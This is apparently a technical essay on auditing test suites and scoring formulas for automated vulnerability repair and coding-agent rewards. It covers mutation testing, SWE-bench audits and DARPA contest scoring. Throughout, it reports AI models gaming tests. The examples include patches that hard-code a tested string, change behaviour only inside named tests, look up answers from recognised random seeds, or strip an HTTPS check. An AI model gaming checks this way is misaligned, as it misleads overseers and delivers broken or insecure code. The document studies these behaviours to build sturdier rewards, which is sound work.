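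Shen and colleagues combine an ordinary fuzzer with a directed one, which follows the exploit's path through the program up to some branch and then leaves it. When each ran for ten minutes, the directed fuzzer found a median of 33 new crashing inputs per bug, and the ordinary one found a median of four. The directed fuzzer also produces inputs that come close to the bug without triggering it, which are among the best inputs for a comparison test.

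Fuzzing can miss differences in patch quality. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* found no statistically significant difference between Kumushi and Codex when their patches were checked with the exploit, the test suite and fuzzed variants. But experts who compared the two tools' patches for 144 bugs, without knowing which tool wrote them, preferred Kumushi's for 68 bugs and Codex's for 39. They rated the patches for the other 37 equal.

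Fuzzers also depend on crashes, and many vulnerabilities don't cause any. For example, plexus-utils, a Java library, unpacks archives into a directory the user chooses. An archive could contain a file named `../escape.txt`, which the library would write outside that directory. In 2016 the developers added a check that the file's full path begins with the directory's path. But the check compared the paths as text, so if the directory was `/tmp/x/target`, it accepted `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f`. An attacker could still write into any neighbouring directory whose name began with the chosen directory's name. The developers fixed this more than nine years later.

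*P2Patch* searches for such gaps with two agents. One writes an exploit, and the other writes a patch that blocks it. The first agent then looks for a different exploit of the same vulnerability in the patched program. If it finds one, the final patch must block that exploit too, and the patching agent tries again. This repeats for at most four rounds.

The researchers ran the system once on each of 101 known vulnerabilities in Java, C and C++, using Claude Haiku 4.5 for both agents. In 41 of the 101 runs, the attacking agent got past a patch that had already blocked the original exploit. With three other models, it did so in 31 to 47% of runs. These figures are upper limits on how often the agent found a different attack. The system confirmed that each new exploit worked and wasn't an exact repeat, but it didn't check whether the exploit was the old one in another form.

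Of the 41 runs that reached a second round, 37% produced another exploit, as did about half of the few runs that reached the third and fourth rounds. Four runs were still producing exploits when the rounds ran out, so a patch may be incomplete when the search ends.

To measure the final patches, the researchers wrote exploits that neither agent saw. One set contains 324 attacks that the developers' official fix blocks. The other contains 66 attacks, on 40 of the vulnerabilities, that still work after the official fix. The researchers compared the patches with those from a single repair attempt by the same model in the same agent program, without an exploit to test against. A vulnerability with no accepted patch scores zero.

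| Average share of held-out exploits blocked | Single attempt | P2Patch |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that the official fix blocks | 78.1% | 84.7% |
| Attacks that survive the official fix | 42.1% | 62.5% |

Most of the gain came from the repeated attacks. Giving the patching agent one working exploit raised the first score by 2.7 percentage points and the second by 5.0, but either gain could be due to chance. The later rounds added another 3.8 and 15.4 points and never lowered a score. Seeing a single exploit can even make a patch narrower. For one archive bug in the Java library hutool, the agent that had seen an exploit repaired only the path that exploit used. Its patch blocked 20% of the held-out attacks, compared with 80% for the patch from the single attempt. The full process cost an average of $2.09 per vulnerability, compared with $0.45 for a single attempt.

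Both scores count only blocked attacks, so a patch that refused every archive would score 100%. *P2Patch* relies on regression tests and two human reviewers to exclude such patches. When the system used GPT-5.6-luna, the reviewers rejected 26 of the 92 patches that passed every automated check. They could reject a patch for adding security risks or tampering with tests, as well as for unintended changes to the program's functions, so some of the 26 may have kept every feature.

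## Measuring how many wrong patches a test suite accepts

The number of tests in a suite is a poor guide to how many wrong patches it accepts. PHP's test suite, with about 18,700 tests, accepted the guard in `range()`, while four tests were enough to separate the five patches for `read_name`. The easiest way to measure a suite is to record which code its tests run. A better way is to plant faults in a correct program and count how many the tests catch. Collecting patches that pass and checking them by other means is the most realistic method, but its results are the hardest to interpret.

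### Running code without checking it

Line coverage is the share of a program's executable lines that at least one test runs. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that the tests produce. An `if` statement has two outcomes, true and false, so full branch coverage requires the tests to produce both. Standard tools compute both measures.

Here is patch A, the correct repair of `read_name`:

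```c
int read_name(const uint8_t *msg, size_t received, uint8_t name[64]) {
    size_t n = msg[0];
    if (n > 64 || n > received)
        return -1;
    memcpy(name, msg + 1, n);
    return n;
}
```

Suppose the suite contains T1, the exploit with n = 200, and a weak version of T2 that sends "Ann" and checks only that the server doesn't crash. T1 takes the error path and "Ann" takes the other one, so together they run every line and both branches of the `if`. Line and branch coverage are both 100%, yet the suite accepts all four wrong patches. Patch B returns an empty name for "Ann" and patch C returns an error, but neither crashes. Patches D and E pass because they handle both messages correctly.

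Measuring coverage on the wrong patches gives no warning either, because the two tests also run every line of each of those.

To catch a fault, a test has to run the faulty code on an input where the fault makes a difference, that difference has to reach the result, and the test has to compare the result with the right one. Coverage measures only whether the code ran. T1 runs patch D's faulty comparison, but with the one overlong length for which the comparison gives the right answer. For the same reason, Smith and colleagues' generated suite, which reached every branch of a model solution, still led GenProg to produce a broken median function.

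A finer measure counts each condition inside the `if` separately. T1 makes `n > 64` true, so the program never evaluates `n > received`, and "Ann" makes both false. No test in the suite or among T1 to T4 makes `n > received` true. A condition-by-condition report would therefore reveal the need for a test with a message shorter than its stated length.

Low coverage is therefore more informative than high coverage. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that required the music server Navidrome to store the names of each album's image files. A model's patch added the field to the program but didn't create the database column, so the server could not save the names. The benchmark's only test checked that a directory scan finds `cover.jpg`, and it ran 6.7% of the lines the patch had added. Navidrome's existing storage tests fail on this patch, but the benchmark didn't run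 them.

### Planting faults

Mutation testing measures whether the tests check anything. It starts from a correct program and makes many copies, each with one small planted fault. Each copy is a mutant, and the suite kills a mutant if at least one test fails on it. The result is a score:

$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{mutants killed}}{\text{all mutants} - \text{mutants that are still correct}}$$

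The four wrong patches for `read_name` can serve as mutants of patch A:

| Suite | Wrong patches rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | none | 0 of 4 |
| T1, T2 | B, C | 2 of 4 |
| T1, T2, T3 | B, C, D | 3 of 4 |
| T1, T2, T3, T4 | B, C, D, E | 4 of 4 |

Line coverage of patch A reaches 100% in the second row and has nothing more to report, while the score keeps rising.

Four out of four is flattering, though, because T2, T3 and T4 were chosen with these patches in mind. A fairer trial makes routine changes to patch A, of the kind a mutation tool generates without knowing the tests:

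| Change to patch A | Tests that fail |
|---|---|
| Reject n ≥ 64 instead of n > 64 | T4 |
| Reject n > 65 instead of n > 64 | none |
| Reject n ≥ received instead of n > received | T2, T4 |
| Drop the comparison with received | none |
| Reject only if both conditions hold | T1, T3 |
| Drop the copy | T2, T4 |

The same suite now rejects 4 of the 6 wrong patches. It accepts one of the other two because it lacks an exploit with n = 65, and the other because, again, it lacks the short message. With both tests added, the suite rejects all six.

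Some mutants are still correct programs. If the documentation specifies only "an error", a version that returns −2 instead of −1 is as good as patch A, and no test should kill it. A test that does will also reject good patches from other programmers, so running the suite on a few harmless changes of this kind is an easy way to check for false rejection.

The main weakness of mutation testing is that planted faults may not resemble an agent's mistakes. Yao and colleagues tried an existing tool, SWE-ABS, which strengthens a suite partly by planting faults in the reference patch before the tool is given any agent's work. On three benchmarks, the strengthened suites caught only 9.9% of the patches that Yao and colleagues had judged wrong in their own audit. The exact figure deserves some caution because they both built a competing method and decided which patches counted as wrong. Still, even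 a perfect mutation score is weak evidence that a suite will catch kinds of mistakes that were not planted.

### Which rate an audit measures

Suppose a suite accepts a share $a$ of wrong patches and a share $b$ of correct ones, and a share $w$ of the patches it receives are wrong. Then

$$\text{share of accepted patches that are wrong} = \frac{w\,a}{w\,a + (1-w)\,b}$$

If $a$ = 30% and $b$ = 90%, then 25% of accepted patches are wrong for an agent that gets half its patches wrong. With the same tests, 57% of accepted patches are wrong for a weaker agent that gets 80% of its patches wrong.

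Mutation testing estimates $1-a$ for planted faults. Reviewing an agent's patches that passed the tests estimates the left side of the equation, which depends on the agent as well as the tests. A third kind of audit deliberately searches for wrong patches that pass the tests, and reports the share of tasks where it finds at least one. Percentages from these three audits aren't comparable.

### Asking a model to write wrong patches

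Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, reports an audit of the third kind. The figures here come from the November 2026 version. The audit mainly covered SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from Python projects. Each task describes a real issue and checks patches with tests, including those from the developers' fix. Rajan took the first 50 tasks and dropped one whose reference patch failed in the test setup. The remaining 49 all come from the astronomy library Astropy and the web framework Django.

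For each task, the audit works like this:

1. An attacking model reads the issue, the tests that a fix must turn from failing to passing, and the first 30 lines of the reference patch, labelled as the fix it must not write. It proposes up to three wrong patches that should pass.
2. The benchmark's own script tests the patches in which the model has enough confidence.
3. A comparison of the changed lines removes copies of the reference patch.
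4. Another model writes a script that calls the changed code with 6 to 12 inputs. The script runs twice on the reference program, to exclude unstable results, and once on each remaining patch.

Rajan calls a task hackable if a passing patch gives a different result from the reference patch on any of these inputs. Of Claude Sonnet 4's 127 patches, 25 passed the tests, across 14 tasks. On three of those tasks, every patch that passed was the real fix, so 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%) were hackable.

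Some of these patches are as crude as patch D. A Django patch always returned the text `memoryview`, because the test used that text. An Astropy patch checked which functions were running and changed its behaviour only inside two named tests.

The same instructions with a stronger attacker gave a very different rate:

| Attacker | Tasks where a patch passed | Hackable tasks | Tasks with a difference on an input from the issue |
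|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 28.6% | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5, average of three runs | 65.3% | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5 without the reference patch, average of three runs | 49.0% | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The tests were the same in every row, but a weak suite counts as hackable only if the attacker is good enough to find a wrong patch that applies cleanly, passes the new tests and breaks none of the old ones. The result also depends on chance. Sonnet 5.5 found 28 or 29 hackable tasks in each of three runs, but 35 different ones in total. An attack rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which attacker was used and how many attempts it had.

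The last row is closest to training, since a model in reinforcement learning doesn't normally see the reference patch. Without that patch to avoid, 28 of the attacker's 91 passing patches matched the real fix, compared with 6 of 141 when it could see the excerpt. The attacker described one of the 28 as the "minimal true fix". When the fix is only a line or two, the shortest way to pass the tests may be to fix the bug.

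The model may also have written real fixes from memory. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows GPT-5.2 reproducing the reference patch for one of these 49 tasks from a short hint. An audit that counted every passing "exploit" as wrong would have included these real fixes among the wrong patches the tests accepted.

The 57.8% could be too low, because more attempts could only raise it, or too high, because some of the differing patches may be valid alternatives. The last column is therefore a useful stricter count. For Sonnet 4's attack, a person read the 20 passing patches left after the line comparison, and counting only those the reader called real hacks gives 8 of 49 tasks (16.3%). No person read the 179 differing patches from Sonnet 5.5.

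Rajan also checked whether hackable tasks had inflated public scores. Across 134 submissions to the benchmark, the solve rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack than on other tasks of similar difficulty. But the gap was nearly as large (27.1 points) for the 32 tasks on which Sonnet 5.5 could pass the tests at all, with or without hacking. When Rajan pooled three attacks, there was still some evidence of a modest extra effect from weak tests.

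### Wrong patches in training data

Rajan also examined patches that test suites had already accepted, in data used to train a model called SWE-agent-LM-32B. The data consists of 5,016 records of agents at work, released with SWE-smith, a collection of repair tasks. Each record was kept only if its patch passed the task's tests. Most of the bugs had been planted, and for those the reference patch just reverses the planted change.

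Rajan set aside patches identical to the reference patch and ran one differing patch per task in 12 projects. That produced usable results for 873:

- 530 (60.7%) gave a different result from the reference patch on some input.
- 169 (19.4%) did so on a case that the issue describes.
- 60 (6.9%) were wrong fixes, in the judgment of Claude Opus 5.5.

Of the other 109 patches in the 19.4%, the model labeled 18 unclear and 91 harmless, with differences such as the order of a list. In 15 of the harmless cases, the trained patch followed the issue more closely than the reference patch did. A second model, which wasn't shown the first model's verdicts, agreed that 56 of the 60 were wrong and labeled another 32 patches wrong, so the estimate ranges from 6.4% to 10.5%.

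Claude models wrote the inputs and judged every case, with no human labelling, so they could all miss the same errors. The 12 projects also weren't a random sample. The same procedure gave 5.4% for the training data of another model, R2EGym-32B, and 2.3% for a sample from NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces.

A few per cent may not sound like much, but some of the wrong fixes are worrying. One recognised the random seeds used in the tests and looked up the answers in a table. Another removed the HTTPS check from a login service, which is a security hole that the tests had rewarded. (What such examples do to the trained model is a separate question.)

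### Telling a different patch from a wrong one

The drop from 60.7% to 6.9% comes entirely from deciding which differences matter, which people also find hard. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) studied patches by three repair tools that had passed SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed with their fix. When Wang, Pradel and Liu ran all the project's tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed, so running the whole suite is one easy improvement.

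They then had a language model write tests on which the patch and the reference patch gave different results, and found such a test for 29.6% of the passing patches. They inspected 77 of these patches by hand, with the issue, the code and the failing test in front of them:

| Verdict | Patches |
|---|---|
| Incorrect | 22 (28.6%) |
| Correct | 4 (5.2%) |
| Uncertain | 51 (66.2%) |

Two thirds remained uncertain, often because the issue didn't specify the expected behavior. If a reward rejected every patch that differs from the reference patch, it would probably reject many correct ones.

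Yao and colleagues tried to automate this decision. For each passing patch, an agent lists the requirements in the task description, looks for code that the official tests never ran, and writes tests for the gaps it suspects. A test has to pass on the reference patch and fail on the patch under review. A second agent then uses the task description, not the reference patch, to throw out tests for behaviour the description doesn't require.

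This procedure rejected 1,545 of 4,487 passing patches, or 34.4%. The rate was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, 29.2% on the newer SWE-bench Pro and 43.5% on DeepSWE, whose creators wrote its tests from scratch to avoid weak ones. In one task, for the library catalogue Open Library, the program had to count the notes it failed to move. The test contained exactly one such note, so a patch that always returned 1 passed.

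In Rajan's audit of a later version of DeepSWE, models confirmed 12 of 1,344 passing patches (0.9%) as wrong. At an earlier stage of the audit, 542 patches (40%) had given a different result from the reference patch on a stated requirement, which is close to Yao and colleagues' 43.5%. Two models agreed that 47 of those patches were wrong, and a stricter review reduced the 47 to 12. Much of the gap between 0.9% and 43.5% probably comes from how much proof each audit required, although the audits also used different patches and Rajan left out tasks that the maintainers had already fixed.

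I would trust neither figure as the true rate of wrong patches. Yao and colleagues' results also depend on the procedure. A version that takes less work, reusing each new test on every patch for the same task, rejected 1,863 patches on three of the benchmarks, but the full audit had accepted about half of them. For one task, all 30 patches failed a generated test because the description had two reasonable readings and the test required the less common one.

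### Mistakes by generated tests and model judges

Once an audit finds a wrong patch, a model can write a test that rejects it, but that test may also reject a correct patch. Rajan had Sonnet 4 write such tests for the hackable tasks and ran each one on the reference patch first. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) rejected the reference patch, which was the developers' own fix. Some of the tests imported a module from the wrong place, and one expected Django's `escape()` function, which encodes HTML, to decode it.

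Tests that pass on the reference patch can still be useless if they also pass on the wrong patch. Rajan had a model judge whether each new test would block its target, then ran the tests to find out. The model said yes 92 times, and execution could settle 61 of those verdicts:

| What happened when the test ran | Verdicts |
|---|---|
| It passed on the reference patch and failed on the wrong one | 31 |
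| It failed on the reference patch | 14 |
| It passed on both | 16 |

The judge was right about half the time. Before Rajan added the check against the reference patch, the judge declared seven of eight hackable tasks repaired, but execution confirmed only one. Later attempts went better. Further searching raised the number of wrong fixes in the SWE-smith data to 324, and a model produced a working test for 290 of them. Running each test on both patches confirmed that it worked.

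Model judges also perform poorly when they read an agent's work without running anything. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, gave models 517 records of coding sessions, about half of them containing reward hacking. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when given one session at a time and 63% when it could compare several. These are macro F1 scores, which reflect both missed hacks and false alarms, rather than the share of hacks caught. A model generated the sessions, and newer judges may do better, but these scores are too low for a judge to replace a test that someone can run.

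The audit scripts need checking as well. One of Rajan's scripts applied the parts of a patch that fit, silently dropped the rest and ran the tests. The audit should stop with an error if any part of a patch doesn't apply.

### Correct patches that the tests reject

An audit of passing patches can't find false rejections, which are correct patches that fail the tests. OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Verified looked at failures instead. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of these tasks.

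That percentage applies to the 138 difficult tasks, which are 27.6% of the benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of all 500, and nobody reviewed the rest in this audit. The faults were mostly of two kinds:

- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests insisted on a detail of the developers' implementation. One test for the code checker Pylint imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentions. A correct patch that used another name failed immediately.
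- In 18.8%, the tests checked extra behaviour. A fix to the mathematics library SymPy had resolved three separate issues. The task described one of them, but the tests covered all three.

Tests like these also reward models for what they remember. One Django task required a parameter called `edit_only`, though the description doesn't explicitly state this requirement. GPT-5.2 solved the task after recalling in its reasoning that Django had introduced such a parameter around version 4.1.

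OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then audited it and withdrew the recommendation. The audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026), estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A filter selected 286 suspicious tasks. Agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken. Both groups found task descriptions that omitted or contradicted what the tests required, and tests that were too strict. They disagreed most about tests that check too little, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%.

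*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair of the benchmark that took 23 engineers 404 hours and changed or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. Faults that make correct patches fail account for 403 of these tasks, and tests that check too little account for only 34.

That imbalance arose partly because the engineers didn't write new tests, so they discarded nearly every task whose tests they found too weak. Rajan tried to get wrong patches past the tests for 100 of the 642 tasks in the new release, and succeeded on 23. One task required a security option that rejects untrusted arguments, but the accepted patch rejected only the two arguments in the test. So months of work on a benchmark's false rejections can still leave many false acceptances.

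Dan and colleagues' best check against false rejection is blind reimplementation. After one engineer corrected a task description, a second, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, wrote a solution from the corrected description alone. Dan and colleagues added the correction to the benchmark only if this solution passed the hidden tests. One solution is a small sample, because a suite that rejects 30% of correct patches would still accept a single correct patch 70% of the time. If a suite accepts all 30 of 30 independent correct patches, its true rejection rate is probably below 10%.

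These benchmarks consist mainly of ordinary bugs and new features, so their percentages don't apply to vulnerability repair. The same methods can be used there, though, and they need only a reference patch or, for a new bug, a carefully reviewed patch.

### An order of work

Someone auditing a suite before using it as a reward could proceed as follows:

1. Run the whole suite several times on the unpatched program and on the reference patch. The unpatched program must fail and the reference patch must pass every time. Dan and colleagues confirmed the equivalent for all 642 tasks in their release.
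2. Measure line and condition coverage on the reference patch, and write a test for any part that never runs.
3. Plant faults in the reference patch. Include a deletion, a refusal, a special case for the known exploit and an over-restriction, then shift each limit by one and remove each condition in turn. Add a test for every wrong version that survives.
4. Plant a few harmless changes too, such as a different error code or a renamed internal function. Loosen any test that rejects one.
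5. Ask the strongest available model for wrong patches that pass, in several separate runs. Compare each passing patch with the reference patch by running both, and discard those that turn out to be real fixes.
6. Take a random sample of the patches that the optimiser itself gets past the tests. Run them beside the reference patch, and have a person read those that differ on documented behaviour.
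7. Take a sample of its failed patches as well, and have a person look for correct ones. If the description seems unclear, ask a programmer who hasn't seen the reference patch to write a fix from it.
8. Before adding any new test, run it on the reference patch, on any other patches known to be correct and on the wrong patch it is meant to catch. Then repeat the first step.

The early steps are cheap. Rajan's first attack cost $1.43 in model fees for 50 tasks, while reading patches takes hours of an engineer's time, so it makes sense to fix the problems that automated steps can find before engineers read any patches. Steps 5 to 7 need repeating whenever a stronger model starts training against the suite, because it may write wrong patches that pass the tests and that the old model couldn't find.

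## Turning test results into one score

A test suite produces a list of passes and failures for each patch, but an optimiser needs a single number. A badly chosen formula can give a patch a high score for breaking the program, even when the tests detect the damage.

The tests for `read_name` show how this happens. T1 and T3 are exploit tests with overlong names, T2 sends "Ann", and T4 sends a 64-byte name, the longest that the server should accept. There are three simple ways to combine their results:

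- **All or nothing:** the score is 1 if the patch passes every test and 0 otherwise.
- **Weighted sum:** every test has a weight, and the score is the total weight of the tests that the patch passes. GenProg used this form.
- **Product:** the score is the share of exploit tests passed, multiplied by the share of functional tests passed.

| Program | All or nothing | Sum, equal weights | Sum, 0.4 per exploit test and 0.1 per functional test | Product |
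|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Patch A (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch B (deletion) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Patch C (refusal) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Patch D (special case) | 0 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Patch E (over-restriction) | 0 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

With equal weights, the unpatched program, which works but is vulnerable, scores 0.5, the same as patch C, which is safe but useless. Patch D scores 0.75 for blocking one of the 191 overflowing lengths.

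Giving the exploit tests more weight, because stopping the attack is the purpose of the repair, can reward a patch that refuses every message. With weights of 0.4 for each exploit test and 0.1 for each functional test, the unpatched program scores 0.2 and patch C scores 0.8, so an optimiser that starts from the unpatched program gains 0.6 by refusing every message. More generally, if the exploit tests have total weight $u$ and all weights add up to 1, the unpatched program passes only the functional tests and scores $1-u$, while patch C passes only the exploit tests and scores $u$. Patch C therefore scores higher than the unpatched program whenever $u$ is greater than one half. Lowering $u$ to 0.2 removes that incentive, but patch D then scores 0.9.

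Equal weights also work badly with a large regression suite. If PHP's roughly 18,700 old tests and one exploit test all had the same weight, the unpatched interpreter would score 0.99995. A patch that fixed the vulnerability but made one old test fail would get the same score.

The all-or-nothing rule avoids these problems and rewards only patch A among the five patches. But it gives the optimiser no signal until an attempt passes every test. If a model fixes a certain bug in 1% of its attempts, a batch of 16 attempts has only a 15% chance of containing a success. At 10% per attempt, the chance is 81%. Starting with easier bugs may therefore be better than changing the formula.

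The product is zero for the unpatched program, the deletion and the refusal, and still gives partial credit to patches D and E. But when the suite is large, losing one feature may barely lower the score. For example, the guard in PHP's `range()`, which fails only the developers' new test, would score 0.99995.

### Partial credit that doesn't pay for broken features

One way to give partial credit safely is to make working features a condition for any credit at all:

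$$R_{\text{gated}}(p) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } p \text{ fails a functional test that the original program passed} \\ 1 & \text{if } p \text{ passes every test} \\ 0.3 \times \text{share of exploit tests passed} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The unpatched program and patches B, C and E all score 0 under this rule, patch D scores 0.15, and patch A scores 1. The guard in `range()` scores 0.3. That seems fair, because the guard replaced a crash with an error on the call it gets wrong and didn't break anything that worked.

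The factor of 0.3 is a choice, and it should be low. Suppose an agent can easily write patch D, the special case, and has a 30% chance of finding the real fix if it tries, with no score if it fails. Trying for the fix then scores 0.3 on average under either rule. Patch D scores 0.5 under the product, which makes it the better option, but only 0.15 under the gated rule.

Any rule that requires hundreds or thousands of tests to pass is sensitive to unreliable tests. If each of 18,700 tests failed at random once in 100,000 runs, about 17% of correct patches would still fail at least one. Rerunning the failed tests before scoring the patch removes most of these random failures.

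Some builders may also want to reward intermediate steps, such as producing a patch that compiles. This reward should be small, because the unpatched program and patch C also compile.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge multiplied its measures

DARPA had to choose a scoring formula for the Cyber Grand Challenge, a 2016 contest between fully automatic security systems. Each of the seven finalists received a set of small network services as compiled programs and had to defend its own copies while attacking those run by the other six.

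Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain how they designed the scoring. Since a program that does nothing is perfectly secure, they also had to measure whether each service still worked. They multiplied the measures so that a system couldn't win by excelling at only one. The formula for the final appears in DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2013), which DARPA kept updating until the day before the event:

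$$\text{score} = \text{availability} \times \text{security} \times \text{evaluation}$$

- Availability ran from 0 to 1. It was the lower of two marks, one for the functional tests that the service passed and one for its use of time, memory and disk space.
- Security was 2 if no rival's exploit worked against the service in that round, and 1 if any did.
- Evaluation was 1 plus the share of rivals that the system's own exploits broke into.

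A service that failed every functional test scored 0 for the round, however secure it was, while an unpatched service that still worked scored at least 1. Breaking a service was therefore worse than leaving it vulnerable, the opposite of the ordering under the 0.4-and-0.1 sum. The functional score also fell faster than the share of tests passed, so a service that passed half of them got less than half the credit.

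Each service's author supplied a program that could generate thousands of functional tests, each with its own check on the response. DARPA promised to run at least 1,000 of these on every replacement in the qualifying round. The competing systems didn't get the tests, though for some services they received a sample of recorded traffic.

The qualifying round used a different security mark. It was 0 if a replacement stopped none of the organisers' own exploits. Otherwise it was

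$$1 + \frac{r + c}{2}$$

where $r$ is the share of the organisers' exploits that the replacement stopped, and $c$ is 1 if no competitor's exploit worked against it and 0 if any did.

The `read_name` patches show how the two versions differ. Suppose T1 and T3 are the organisers' exploits, a rival attacks with n = 199, and half the functional tests use names longer than 16 bytes. Suppose also that the patches don't affect performance and the system submits no exploits of its own.

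| Program | Qualifying round | One round of the final |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1 |
| Patch A (correct) | 2 | 2 |
| Patches B and C (deletion, refusal) | 0 | 0 |
| Patch D (special case) | 1.25 | 1 |
| Patch E (over-restriction) | less than 1 | less than 1 |

In the qualifying round, patch D would have earned more than 60% of the correct patch's score, because the formula adds a full point if a patch stops at least one of the organisers' exploits. In the final, patch D would have earned no more than the unpatched program.

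The final's scoring could also penalize a correct patch, because installing a new version took the service offline for one round, which scored 0. A service that nobody attacked scored 2 points per round without a patch, so patching it lost 2 points and gained nothing. If rivals broke into the service every round, the patch raised its score from 1 to 2 per round and soon made up for the lost round. Rivals broke into only 20 of the 82 services, and Price and colleagues conclude that waiting for a successful attack before patching would have scored better. A reward for repairs should therefore include its own exploit for every bug, because otherwise a correct fix may earn nothing.

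The organisers included a performance mark because they wanted systems to fix the actual flaw rather than wrap the whole program in general-purpose defences that slow it down. DARPA's *Scoring a Challenge Binary Set* defines the increase in processor time as the total used over all the tests, divided by the total for the organisers' own patched version of the service, minus 1. In the final, an increase of up to 5% did not lower the mark.

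But the services were so small that one extra page of memory could reduce availability to zero. To leave some room, the organisers had padded every program with a PDF file and a checksum calculation that the service didn't need. Teams found that they could remove the padding and use the savings to offset the overhead of general-purpose defences. No functional test depended on the padding, so the score rewarded teams for deleting it.

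Price and colleagues advise contest designers to work out in advance what a team would score if it did nothing, only defended, only attacked or mixed its strategies. Doing this led them to change their own formula several times. A repair reward can be checked the same way, by using the complete formula to score the unpatched program, a deletion, a refusal, a special case and an over-restriction. If any of them scores close to a correct patch, the formula needs work even if the tests are good.

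They also regret measuring elapsed time, which varied with the operating system's scheduling. One team's exploits ended in an endless loop, which could slow down a rival's other services. If a repair reward includes a speed limit, the limit should be on processor time, and each patch should run on its own.

### The AI Cyber Challenge required every test to pass

The 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge used a rule much closer to all or nothing. Under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), a patch earned points only if it built, passed every functional test, followed the rules and fixed at least one known vulnerability. A patch was worth up to 6 points and a working exploit up to 2, and both values fell steadily to half by the deadline. Systems could also earn points for judging bug reports and for linking related findings. Zhang and colleagues explain that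 the organisers set the values by how much work a submission saves a developer, so a patch was worth more than an exploit, which only proves that a problem exists.

The functional tests could include all the project's public tests and others the organisers wrote for the challenge. A system might or might not receive a way to run these tests, so its builders had to prepare for both cases.

To judge whether a patch fixed a vulnerability, the organisers gathered the working exploits from all the teams after the deadline, added their own, and grouped them by the underlying vulnerability. A patch had to stop every exploit in that vulnerability's group. According to Zhang and colleagues, the semifinal had required a team to supply its own exploit with each patch, which disadvantaged systems that were good at repairing bugs but poor at finding them.

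Pooling the teams' exploits works well against a patch that special-cases one input. Patch D would have failed as soon as any team submitted an exploit with a length other than 200. But the strength of the check depended on which exploits the teams found. In one example from the scoring guide, one vulnerability has five exploits and another has only one. A patch for the second vulnerability would have counted as a fix if it blocked that single input.

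The contest also penalised inaccurate submissions. If $r$ is the share of a system's submissions on a challenge that were accurate, the organisers multiplied its points for that challenge by

$$1 - (1 - r)^4$$

| Accurate submissions | Points kept |
|---|---|
| 90% | 99.99% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 40% | 87% |
| 25% | 68% |
| 10% | 34% |

The penalty is mild for a system that is right half the time but severe for one that guesses. Suppose a system has a working exploit worth 2 points and no good patch, and it submits 21 guessed patches. If one works, the system has 8 points before the penalty, but only 2 of its 22 submissions are accurate, so its score drops to about 2.5. If none works, its score drops from 2 to 0.34. Ignoring the time factor, guessing raises the expected score only if the chance that one of the patches works is above about three in four.

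A patch counted as inaccurate if it didn't build or didn't fix any vulnerability. A patch that built but failed the functional tests scored 0 without lowering the system's accuracy. DARPA reasoned that programmers normally revise a patch after seeing test results, and that a system might have no way to run the tests itself. Patch D would therefore have reduced the points that a system earned elsewhere in the challenge, but patch C would not. That makes sense in a contest where a system can try again. But when a company installs patches automatically, a patch that breaks the service can do more harm than one that changes nothing, so it should score lower.

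Some rules covered what the tests could not check. A patch scored 0 and counted as inaccurate if it removed a vulnerability by changing the harness (the small program that feeds inputs to the code) or passed the functional tests by changing them. Under the heading "No Superman Defenses", the guide also prohibits unrealistic patches that hide a problem. Its example is a patch that stops a program from freeing the same memory twice by removing every call that frees memory. Patches that avoided the sanitizer, for instance by moving the vulnerable code into a separate process, could lead to disqualification.

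A script can't reliably enforce rules like these, so the organisers reserved the right to review submissions after the round, both automatically and by hand. People can't review every patch when a reward is used to score thousands a day, but they can read a random sample.

### Which tests to show, hide and hold out

A builder also has to decide who sees each test and whether its result affects the score.

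| Group | Can the agent see it? | Does it affect the reward? | Good candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Yes | Yes | Build script, known exploit, regression suite |
| Hidden | No | Yes | Further exploits, boundary tests, developer's test |
| Held-out | No | Never | Tests from another author or tool, expert review |

The visible tests should include what a programmer on the project would normally have. Without a build script or the regression suite, the reward partly measures how well an agent can work out an unfamiliar build system.

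Whether to show the agent the known exploit is a harder choice. Seeing it helps the agent reproduce the bug, but when Le and colleagues showed an agent readable exploits, its pass rate rose far more on the exploit test than on the developer's test. A reasonable compromise is to show one exploit and hide several variants, so that a patch like D passes the visible test but fails the hidden ones.

The agent should still know the requirement behind every hidden test. For `read_name`, the task description should say that names may be up to 64 bytes long, while the specific messages used in the tests stay hidden. Price and colleagues gave the teams a practice scorer without stating exactly how they measured performance, partly to prevent gaming. Some teams misunderstood the measure as a result, and Price and colleagues now recommend making metrics transparent.

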